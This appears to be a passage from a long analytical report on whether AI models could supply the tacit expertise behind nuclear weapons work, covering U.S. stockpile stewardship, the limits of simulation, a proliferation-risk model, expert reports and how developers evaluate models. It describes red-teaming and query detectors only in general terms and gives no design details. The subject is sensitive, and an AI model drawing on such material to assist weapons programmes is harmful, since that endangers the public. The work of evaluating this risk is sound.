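There is a good case that designer judgment is a form of pattern recognition, which a model could learn. Suppose a violin restorer can tell at a glance whether a crack is safe to leave, but cannot explain how. That makes it hard to write a manual, but a model could learn from thousands of photographs of cracks, each paired with her decision and a note of what happened to the violin afterwards. Models learned to write good English in much the same way, without anyone first stating all the rules.

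A model trained like this might still be a poor teacher, since it might be no better than the restorer at explaining its verdicts. But an apprentice could show it one crack after another, at any hour and as often as she liked, and learn from its answers, much as young designers learned from their seniors' reactions.

The case is weaker for weapons because designers had no clear outcome to note afterwards for most of their decisions. The restorer sees some of her violins again years later, but weapons designers could test only a small number of the weapons and parts they approved. A model trained on their decisions would learn to reproduce their judgments. It would be right where they were right, but it would also copy any mistakes they all shared and state them just as confidently.

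Where results were rare, younger designers may have learned what their seniors believed as much as what was true. The harsh reviews would have caught ideas that somebody in the room knew to be bad, but they would have been less useful against an error that everyone had learned from the same people.

The opposing case is that judgment requires a place in a community. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, senior managers told Gusterson that confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on scientists' expert judgment. On this view, a senior designer's approval is worth something because she has a reputation to lose and has to face her colleagues if she is wrong. A model has no career or colleagues. McNamara's account also supports this view, since much of what her novices learned was how to be responsible members of the laboratory.

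That argument explains why a laboratory would not let a model approve a design, but it does not show that the model's opinion would be wrong. The codes have no standing in the community either, yet designers rely on them every day because each designer is responsible for how she uses the output. A designer could take responsibility for using a model's advice in the same way, if she could check it.

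An adviser's standing also matters to a team outside the weapons laboratories. Before committing years of effort and scarce material, the team has to trust whoever says the plan will work, as the Glasgow physicists trusted the Russians they had watched. A team advised by a model could judge it only by its past answers, few of which the team could have checked.

Even inside a laboratory, a good model could damage the way people acquire judgment. A young designer who used to take every doubtful result to a senior colleague could ask the model first and bring only the hard cases. The senior colleague would save time, and the results might be better prepared. But the young designer would hear fewer of the offhand remarks that come with easy cases, and senior designers would have fewer chances to learn whose judgment they could trust when they retired.

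## Simulation in place of nuclear tests

Until 1992, American weapons designers could check a simulation by exploding the weapon. The United States then stopped nuclear testing, and its laboratories have since maintained the weapons through stockpile stewardship, a programme of simulation, inspection and smaller experiments. Stewardship is in effect a long trial of how far computation can replace experience, although nobody planned it as one or has agreed on what would count as success.

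### Why the codes needed tests

A bell founder who wants to predict the note of a new bell could write a program based on the physics of vibrating metal. The physics is well understood, but the program would have to simplify the bell's shape and guess some properties of the metal. The founder could adjust the guesses until the program gave the right notes for bells he had already cast. He would have the most reason to trust its predictions for new bells similar to those.

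The weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that most of the physics underlying their codes was settled, but that nobody could calculate all of its consequences for a particular weapon. One designer said they could not even write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them. One estimate was that codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half. A typical code had between 100,000 and a million lines, and choosing the approximations took experience.

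Tests supplied numbers that theory could not. Designers compared each prediction with what they measured and adjusted the code to fit. Predictions almost never matched the measurements exactly, and designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released was within 25 per cent of it. They did not use a new code until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests.

A program with enough adjustable numbers can pass that check for the wrong reason. The founder's program might overestimate the metal's stiffness and underestimate its weight, and the two errors might cancel out until he changed the alloy. According to one weapons designer, nuclear tests had the same problem because they mostly measured the combined effect of everything that happened. Several different calculations could explain a result, and one that looked right could be completely wrong in other circumstances.

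Partly for this reason, between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests were meant to improve understanding of the physics rather than to try out a particular weapon. Even these tests had limits, because the explosion destroyed nearby instruments almost at once. The designers had an interest in defending testing, but the problem they described is familiar to anyone who fits a complicated model to a few results.

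### What the tests could prove

Tests never established reliability by counting successes. If *n* identical weapons are tested and all of them work, the lowest reliability that is still compatible with the results, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is

r = 0.05^(1/n)

Three successful tests in a row would be compatible with a reliability as low as 37 per cent. Showing that at least 95 per cent of the weapons would work would take 59 successes in a row. The laboratories could not afford that many tests. McNamara (2006) reports in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* that a very complicated test could cost tens of millions of dollars and involve hundreds of people. She found that military planners instead trusted the laboratories because of their long record of designing many different weapons that worked.

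Testing also let the laboratories replace weapons before they grew old. McNamara (2002) explains in *Representing Time* that the laboratories expected to replace a weapon with a newer type after 15 to 20 years, and that the average age of the stockpile never exceeded 15 years. In Inkstick's *Does the US Need New Plutonium Pits?*, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, says, "We never worried about aging." Preparing a test took six months to five years, and several tests were always in preparation, so newcomers could learn by helping with real projects.

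When testing and orders for new weapons ended in 1992, the laboratories lost new results to check the codes against, a steady supply of new weapons, and their main way of training people. Faster computers could help with the first loss but not much with the other two.

### Computers, experiments and inspections

The laboratories had traditionally opposed a test ban. In an account published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the official who devised stewardship recalls looking for a way to give the president a test-ban treaty and the Defense Department a dependable deterrent. Gusterson later interviewed ten people who had attended Hazel O'Leary's meeting with the laboratory directors in May 1993. In an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, he writes that one director finally offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received as much money as before. The programme's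 annual budget was $4.5 billion at the start and more than $8 billion by 2015.

Some of the money bought supercomputers. The laboratories also built large experimental machines, including the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore. They continued underground experiments with plutonium that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes the aim as shifting the basis for confidence from explosions to "science-based validated simulation".

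The old tests remained useful after the new computers arrived. Gusterson writes that one of the laboratories' new problems was how to use modern physics to understand test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets. Designers also had to rewrite two-dimensional codes in three dimensions for a new kind of supercomputer. Better codes can help designers learn more from old measurements, but the laboratories have had no new measurements from full tests since 1992.

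Livermore's laser shows how codes can fail when people try something new. The laser was meant to make a tiny sample of fuel release more fusion energy than the laser put in. A former director had predicted success by late 2012, but according to a government report from that year, cited by Gusterson, the experiments were producing less energy than the codes predicted. The laboratory succeeded only in December 2022, after years of further experiments. This is good evidence that experts with excellent computers can be too optimistic, but weaker evidence about the stockpile, because the codes for existing weapons are fitted to full tests of similar designs, whereas nobody had done the laser experiment before.

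### Putting a number on confidence

Each year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of the forces that would use the weapons assess whether the stockpile is safe and reliable and whether any problem requires a nuclear test. The directors rely on simulations, inspections, experiments and reviews by colleagues. The National Academies found that these reviews had become increasingly important since 1992 but were "not a substitute for weapons tests".

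Since about 2000, the laboratories have also tried to state their confidence more formally, using a method known as the quantification of margins and uncertainties. The margin, M, is the distance between how something should perform and the point at which it would fail. The uncertainty, U, is how far the experts think their estimate of that distance could be wrong. They then compare the two:

confidence ratio = M / U

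Suppose a piano maker tunes a string to a tension of 70 units and expects it to snap at 90, which leaves a margin of 20. If her estimate of the snapping point could be wrong by 10, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2 and the string should hold. If it could be wrong by 25, the margin is the same but the ratio is 0.8, and the string might snap.

This makes part of an expert's judgment explicit. A colleague who thinks that 10 is too low can challenge the figure and ask where it came from, which is harder to do when an expert says only that the string looks sound. A Livermore publication that McNamara quotes called the method a better way to certify weapons than testing, because it makes people look for gaps in their understanding. But someone still has to judge how large the uncertainty is. If the string has corroded in a way the piano maker has never seen, her ratio of 2 will be wrong and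 the calculation will not show it.

Another approach is to increase the margin. In 2006 Congress gave $25 million for further study of a Reliable Replacement Warhead, whose designers would leave so much room for error that the laboratories could certify it without a test. Congress later stopped the project. A design with larger margins can tolerate more mistakes, but it also differs more from tested designs. Which of these matters more depends on how accurate the codes are for designs unlike those already tested, and a full test would be the most direct way to find out.

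### Dinosaurs and drunk drivers

McNamara spent six years at Los Alamos, starting in 1997, and found that many of the older experts felt the loss personally. When one engineer heard that an anthropologist was studying the laboratory, he confused her subject with palaeontology, asked whether she usually studied dinosaurs, and then said that he and his colleagues were dinosaurs. Between 1993 and 1996, the laboratory had hired about 115 scientists and engineers, while more than 400 had left.

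She watched one retired man write notes on data from a test in the 1980s. He explained that many things could affect the quality of the data and that someone who had never worked on a test might not know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he told her. Much of this was relational knowledge, since he was writing it down. Later users of the data would need it, because a code adjusted to fit a faulty measurement will also be wrong.

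A senior designer whom she calls Robert worried about how anyone would recognise an expert in future. He said weapons designers had proved themselves through nuclear tests, whereas lawyers and doctors have examinations. Gusterson similarly argues that testing had ranked people as well as checking weapons. In 1995 a designer told him that an inexperienced colleague with a computer code was like a drunk driver who wrongly thinks his judgment is excellent. According to The MIT Press Reader, newcomers now see explosions only on screens and in virtual reality, whereas watching real ones had given designers scientific intuition and respect for the weapons' power.

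The people who mourned the end of testing had often also lost status. The groups that measured explosions had been among the most powerful in the laboratory, but they then hired few people, and by 2000 the average age of technical staff in their division was 49. McNamara interprets their efforts to preserve their knowledge partly as a way to assert that they still mattered. They admitted that much of the equipment they knew how to use was becoming obsolete. Some of the lost knowledge was therefore skill in carrying out tests, which the laboratories would miss mainly if they had to test again.

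McNamara also doubts that archives can preserve knowledge by themselves. A drawing or memo made sense to people preparing a test together, but once that work ends, later readers have to find a new use for the document. She thinks shared work in which newcomers can take on responsibility matters more. By 2006 she judged the American weapons programmes "remarkably healthy" and saw no open challenge to the credibility of the deterrent, although MacKenzie and Spinardi had feared that knowledge would fade.

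Her evidence shows that the community survived, but not that its judgments are still correct. Outsiders could not check most of those judgments, so the lack of a public challenge is little evidence of their accuracy. The designers Gusterson met on his last visit to Livermore were very confident, partly because the codes agreed with experiments and partly because the designers agreed with one another. The agreement between codes and experiments is real evidence, but the designers' agreement is less persuasive because they may share mistakes.

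Gusterson was also struck that within about a decade Livermore went from insisting that tests were essential to saying that they were not. The laboratory probably changed its position partly because it learned that it could manage without tests and partly because the government offered to pay for the alternative. Ray Kidder's view is useful because he disagreed with his laboratory both before and after the change. He thought the weapons could remain reliable without tests, but only if the country replaced old ones with identical copies. Under stewardship, however, each refurbishment changes the weapons a little, and designers have to judge whether the changes matter.

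Kidder's plan would require less judgment from designers but more from the people who make the parts. The trouble with Fogbank suggests that exact copying can also be difficult. The two approaches carry risk at different stages of the work, and both still need experienced people.

### New skill from old weapons

John Browne, a former director of Los Alamos, described the change as replacing a sequence of design, test and production with one of surveillance, evaluation and response. Inspectors take weapons out of service and look for signs of ageing, and specialists decide whether what they find is harmless. The laboratories had monitored weapons and replaced ageing parts throughout the Cold War, but newer types usually replaced those weapons before they grew very old. Inspectors now see weapons that have been in service for much longer.

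Sims found that this work created new tacit knowledge, so a laboratory that trains good inspectors has gained a skill while losing others. A violin restorer similarly knows things the maker did not, such as which cracks have been stable for a century and which are spreading, because the maker never saw his instruments at that age. Restorers learn this by examining many old violins and discussing them with colleagues.

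The anthropologist Joseph Masco, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, says the original hope for stewardship was to put both the bombs and their makers' knowledge into a "deep freeze" at 1992 levels. The new skill is a sign that this did not happen. It doesn't show whether the laboratories are better or worse off, because an inspector can find a change that nobody has seen before but still needs a code or a designer to determine how it would affect the weapon.

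### The renewed argument over testing

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* notes that Congress and successive administrations have repeatedly considered whether stewardship is enough. The question came up again at the end of October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Fox News that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The laboratories were already doing such experiments, so Wright's explanation implied a very different policy from Trump's announcement.

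Supporters of explosive testing can point to weaknesses that the laboratories have acknowledged. *What's Impacting Assurance in the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile?*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says that Los Alamos and Livermore jointly reported a "capability gap" in 2014 in evaluating how the plutonium in the weapons would perform. Two years later JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, identified the same gap. The laboratories had an interest in reporting it, since a gap is a reason to fund new equipment, but JASON's agreement makes it more credible. The gap is in what experiments can measure, and it is not evidence that the weapons would fail. Some critics add that stewardship has made refurbishing weapons slow and expensive and that testing would cost less.

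A few new nuclear tests would do little to prove reliability, for the statistical reason given above. They could be more useful for checking the codes, especially if a result was far from the prediction. But the United States already has data from more than 1,000 tests, so if every country resumed testing, rivals with less data might learn more. Resuming tests could therefore be a bad decision for the United States even if it helped American designers.

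*From Stewardship to Transformation* (Budil, Mason and McGill, December 2025) contains essays by the laboratory directors on the future of their laboratories. Thom Mason of Los Alamos wrote about the change from sustaining weapons to modernizing them, and Laura McGill of Sandia titled her essay "Beyond Stewardship". If modernization leads to designs that differ more from tested ones, the laboratories will rely more on their codes than they did when they refurbished old weapons. The laboratories' record since 1992 would be a less reliable guide to how well they will do.

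### A newcomer without the old tests

The American laboratories began stewardship with weapons whose designs had already worked. Most of the time they have had to decide whether a small change matters, which is easier than deciding whether an untried design will work. They also had the old measurements to check their codes against, and people who remembered how those measurements were made. Stewardship therefore does not show that simulation can replace experience for everyone.

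A newcomer would have none of these. A conversational model could explain in general how simulations work and why they mislead people, but it could not supply measurements that governments keep secret. Without them, neither the model nor the user could estimate the likely error in a prediction, and the results might look just as precise as those from a code checked against hundreds of tests. The bell founder's apprentice would have the same problem if he copied the program but had never cast a bell and had no list of the notes that earlier bells produced.

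The American advantage is also shrinking as designers with test experience retire. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last test is now about 64. Stewardship will increasingly depend on people who never saw a test, and without explosions it may be hard to tell if they lack the veterans' judgment.

A newcomer who wanted a much simpler weapon might not need codes as good as the American ones. In 1944 Los Alamos had punched-card machines whose results people did not entirely trust, and for weeks a group of women, many of them scientists' wives, did the same arithmetic on mechanical calculators. The laboratory made up for its poor computing with a great many experiments.

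## What has been measured and claimed about AI and nuclear expertise

Most direct claims about whether AI can supply nuclear expertise come from interviews, workshops and one mathematical simulation. None is based on a trial in which people tried to learn part of the work with and without AI. The biology trials are still the closest measured evidence.

### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI may reduce tacit-knowledge barriers because models trained on open scientific literature and manuals might guide people with little experience. They also think companies will create this ability unintentionally. Nobody would build a specialised nuclear program without a customer for it, but developers improve general models across mathematics, coding and science because that helps sell them for other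 uses.

The article offers little evidence that AI conveys tacit knowledge. Allison and Herzog cite a 2023 OpenAI publication for the claim about guiding inexperienced people. They acknowledge in their notes that high scores on standard tests can be misleading, and that people still need to review even the best models' work on complex, high-stakes tasks. They describe a worst case in which leading systems rival whole teams of weapons designers within a few years, but do not test whether this is likely.

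Most of the article is about whether other countries would notice a secret weapons programme. Its central quantity is the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is a state's ability to evade detection, D is the international community's ability to detect it, and t is the number of years since 2025. Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, and a negative value means detection is ahead. They chose these values, which nobody has measured, to express a general view that detection currently has the advantage, and they call the index a heuristic, not a prediction.

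The ability to evade detection then grows along an S-shaped curve:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here g is the growth rate, and the ceiling of 120 represents limits AI cannot remove, such as the supply of material. Detection improves in two steps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven, because governments have tended to improve it in bursts after a crisis.

Allison and Herzog's simulation uses three growth rates, all of which describe technology in general. The slowest is a doubling every 36 months, similar to the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery. The middle rate is a doubling every 25 months, the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. The fastest is a doubling every seven months, a reported rate for some AI abilities. Allison and Herzog assume that a state's ability to hide a weapons programme would grow just as fast, but no measurement supports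 that assumption.

### What the simulation's results depend on

To turn the index into a risk, Allison and Herzog assume that states start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. They also need the chance that others detect a programme:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

This formula works almost like a switch. The chance is about 98 per cent when evasion is ten points behind detection, 55 per cent when they are level, and 12 per cent when evasion is ten points ahead. It never falls below 10 per cent. The expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is therefore close to

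0.05 × 0.9 × (10 − c)

where c is the year in which evasion overtakes detection. This shortcut nearly reproduces the published results:

| Assumed doubling time | Year evasion overtakes detection | Shortcut | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 25 months | 4.4 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 7 months | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An expected number of 0.17 undetected attempts means a 16 per cent chance of at least one, and 0.40 means a 33 per cent chance. These results depend mainly on the overtaking date, which follows from the assumed growth rate. Growth faster than a seven-month doubling would raise the expected number only slightly, because it would be just 0.45 even if evasion were far ahead from the first day.

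Allison and Herzog also simulate a "moonshot", a programme of large, early investments in detection. With the slowest growth, it cuts the expected number from 0.17 to 0.003, and they say detection stays ahead. But in their equations, evasion catches up about four months after the decade ends unless detection improves again. With the fastest growth, the investment barely helps, and they conclude that governments would then do better to control the technology and reduce states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

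The highest risk comes from also assuming that more states would try once evasion was far enough ahead. When Allison and Herzog let the rate of attempts rise to four times its starting value, the expected number under the fastest growth goes from 0.40 to 1.44. They admit that they chose these settings for plausibility because there is no precedent. They support the starting rate partly by counting secret programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that stayed secret.

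The simulation can show what follows if evasion improves faster than detection, but not whether AI reduces tacit-knowledge barriers, because skill is not one of its variables. Allison and Herzog combine machine tools, software and AI advice in a single number, P, so P could rise because of better tools even if no one learned anything from talking to an AI.

### Why a technology may spread without helping

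The political scientist Alexander Montgomery expects new technologies to make little net difference. His *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* describes four stages. After acquiring a technology, a state must still put it into use and then reorganise existing systems around it. In the fourth stage, other states try to contain the effects, for example through arms control. Missing tacit knowledge can stop a state at the second stage, and bad management can stop it at the third.

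Montgomery's main example is A. Q. Khan's supply network, which he chose as a case where the spread of technology should have helped. The centrifuge plans that Khan stole from a European consortium were incomplete and inaccurate, and they didn't explain the designers' choices. The consortium had also already abandoned the design. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its eventual design, while countries that developed a simpler centrifuge themselves took two years on average. Iran and Libya had the same difficulties with what they got from Khan. Intelligence agencies could also trace the network's shipments because Khan's customers used the same parts. Montgomery concludes that the network slowed proliferation overall.

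The comparison between six years and two is weaker than it looks. Montgomery says the states that seek help are often the ones least able to use it, so Pakistan might have been slow without Khan's plans too. North Korea did better than Iran or Libya because it chose a better design and soon made the parts itself. Montgomery accepts that this probably enlarged its stockpile, though it did not bring forward North Korea's first test, in 2006, which used plutonium.

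Montgomery discusses AI mainly as a way to find secret programmes and says little about it as an adviser. He notes that results so far have varied; in one pilot study, software that searched news articles missed proliferation risks that experts already knew about. His view of AI as a source of know-how therefore rests largely on Khan's network, but a conversational model can answer questions, unlike a set of stolen plans.

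Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's history is about hardware, which took special skill to use. They argue that general-purpose AI is already on sale everywhere, so states probably have people who know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where a community of drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations.

This is a good answer to the claim that states would struggle to adopt AI, but it is less convincing about nuclear work. The army wanted people who could fly drones, and the racers already had much of that skill. Somebody who is good at questioning an AI model still lacks a machinist's manual skill and a designer's judgment, and a programme would still have to turn the answers into working parts. But if much of the missing knowledge is relational and the model contains it, the answers could remove some of the difficulty that Khan's customers had, though neither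 side has measured how much.

### What the expert reports conclude

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, come closest to Montgomery's position. Their year-long study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), funded by an American defence agency, drew on surveys and interviews of specialists. They conclude that AI has not removed the main barriers to nuclear weapons, which are physical and expensive, and that it cannot replace hands-on learning. The specialists thought AI was most valuable to people who are already skilled, because they can spot its errors. Many added that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers.

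That last argument is plausible but too broad. The Boston novices also needed answers to basic questions, but most of those with AI kept their cells alive. Bajema and Zarka say they relied on expert opinion because there are few historical cases or good datasets, and they recommend regular tests of how much AI models improve people's capabilities. They also expect their conclusion to become less certain if AI systems gain capable robot bodies.

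The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published a more pessimistic report two months later. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* and wrote that AI could make tacit knowledge "more accessible" or speed up research by identifying dead ends. Several specialists were seriously concerned that AI and advanced manufacturing could make nuclear material easier to obtain, but they also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a weapons programme.

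The report by Shaw and colleagues is only weak evidence that AI conveys tacit knowledge, because it makes the claim in a single sentence and cites no test. They say the report does not represent a consensus and that they were not focusing on whether AI helps less capable groups get nuclear weapons. The two reports could both be right, since Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can help put some expert insights into words.

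Two other reports concern the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian facilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, concludes in its *Research Update* (2026) that AI is more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones, and that physical barriers and established security greatly reduce the risk. It identifies access to material as the main obstacle for an attacker, ahead of nuclear knowledge.

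In the VCDNP report *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) reach similar conclusions. They expect AI to help attackers mainly with gathering and processing information, though some of their experts noted that older software could already sift large amounts of data. Both reports came out of the same workshops in 2025 and the Forum paid for them, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

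The Forum's members would benefit if others did most of the prevention work. Its report suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may deserve more attention than the capabilities of AI models, and Case Lackner and Kara say the responsibility will fall "disproportionately" on nuclear security specialists. But they give good reasons. AI developers cannot foresee every way of misusing a model against every facility, and they lose control of models they release for anyone to download.

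The workshops focused on theft and sabotage, which could be discussed without classified information about weapons, and left out the skills of weapons designers and machinists. The two reports therefore support the view that material is the bottleneck for a small group of attackers, but provide little evidence about how much AI would help a state that already had material.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses research on advanced AI. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, its findings on biological and chemical weapons are that AI can help people by writing laboratory instructions and troubleshooting experiments, but that there is substantial uncertainty about how much this adds to the real risk, because the weapons are still difficult to make in practice. The uncertainty should be at least as great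 for nuclear weapons, since much less of the work is open to study.

### What questions and conversations can test

AI developers test their models before release and describe the results in documents called system cards. Two common methods are question-and-answer tests and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from a model.

Suppose examiners want to know whether an AI model could teach someone to tune a piano. They could ask experienced tuners to write questions about the order of the work and the causes of common faults, then compare the model's answers with tuners' answers. A high score would show that the model has the explicit knowledge the questions cover. The model could also have some relational knowledge, if the tuners asked about tricks they had never seen in a book.

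Examiners can only ask about what somebody has put into words, so they can't test for a factor that every tuner has overlooked. A high score also wouldn't show that a pupil could learn from the model to turn a tuning pin by a small enough amount. A low score would be more informative, because a model that gets the order of the work wrong will probably mislead its pupils. Such a model might still help a pupil work out why a string keeps slipping.

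Red-teaming is closer to how people use a conversational model, because the specialist can ask follow-up questions and share pictures. But specialists know which details to mention and notice bad advice, so they may get more out of the model than a beginner would. They may also underrate a simple explanation that a beginner badly needs, because they learned it years ago. In either case, they are judging the model's answers, and no one has carried out the task using them.

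To measure the transfer of a skill such as piano tuning, researchers would need a randomized trial in which beginners tuned real pianos, followed by a retention test. A similar trial for nuclear weapons work would mean teaching people to do that work. Researchers could substitute a harmless craft, but only people with access to classified information could judge how closely it resembled the real work, and they might not be allowed to explain their judgment.

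### Safeguards against harmful questions

Anthropic has worked with the NNSA on detecting harmful nuclear queries. A partnership like this makes sense because an AI company doesn't know on its own which questions should worry it. A weapons agency does know, and it can help sort examples without revealing the secrets that make some of them dangerous.

Testing a detector means measuring how many harmful queries it catches and how many harmless ones it stops, such as a student's questions about reactors. These figures measure how well the detector recognises a question, not what the person asking would have learned from the answer or whether she could have used it. A detector's accuracy therefore doesn't indicate how much information about nuclear weapons the model contains.

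The Frontier Model Forum mentions detectors of this kind and the removal of some information from models as possible safeguards, but adds that researchers do not yet know how well removal works. It also finds that nuclear knowledge is harder to divide into harmful and harmless than knowledge of biology or chemistry, so it is difficult to decide what a safeguard should block.

### What outsiders can check

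Secrecy makes it hard for developers to test their own models. The Frontier Model Forum says that without realistic information about threats, companies struggle to design good tests or decide which results should count as dangerous. In future work, it aims to design tests that don't depend on classified information. Outsiders could check such tests more easily, but the tests would cover only the public part of the subject, which is the part a model is most likely to have learned.

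Researchers outside the companies also face legal risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, warns that people who study how AI helps with weapons, or publish their results, could accidentally break national security laws or treaties. It adds that much of the relevant data is classified, especially data on how states use AI.

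Even reassuring test results can be hard to publish in detail. If testers reported a model's wrong answer to a particular question, they would help readers rule that answer out. They can safely publish only a general verdict, such as "specialists found no serious concern." That verdict could mean that the model knew little, that its safeguards blocked its answers, or that the specialists had only a few days to test it.

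Developers could still publish many details of their tests without revealing anything about weapons, such as how many questions they used, who marked the answers, how people with only the internet scored, and whether the safeguards were switched on. These details would help readers judge the quality of a test, but readers would have to take the answers on trust. An outside group with security clearance could check the answers, much as JASON reviewed the gap in the weapons laboratories' knowledge of plutonium. The public would then rely on the group's word, which is more credible than a developer's word about its own product.
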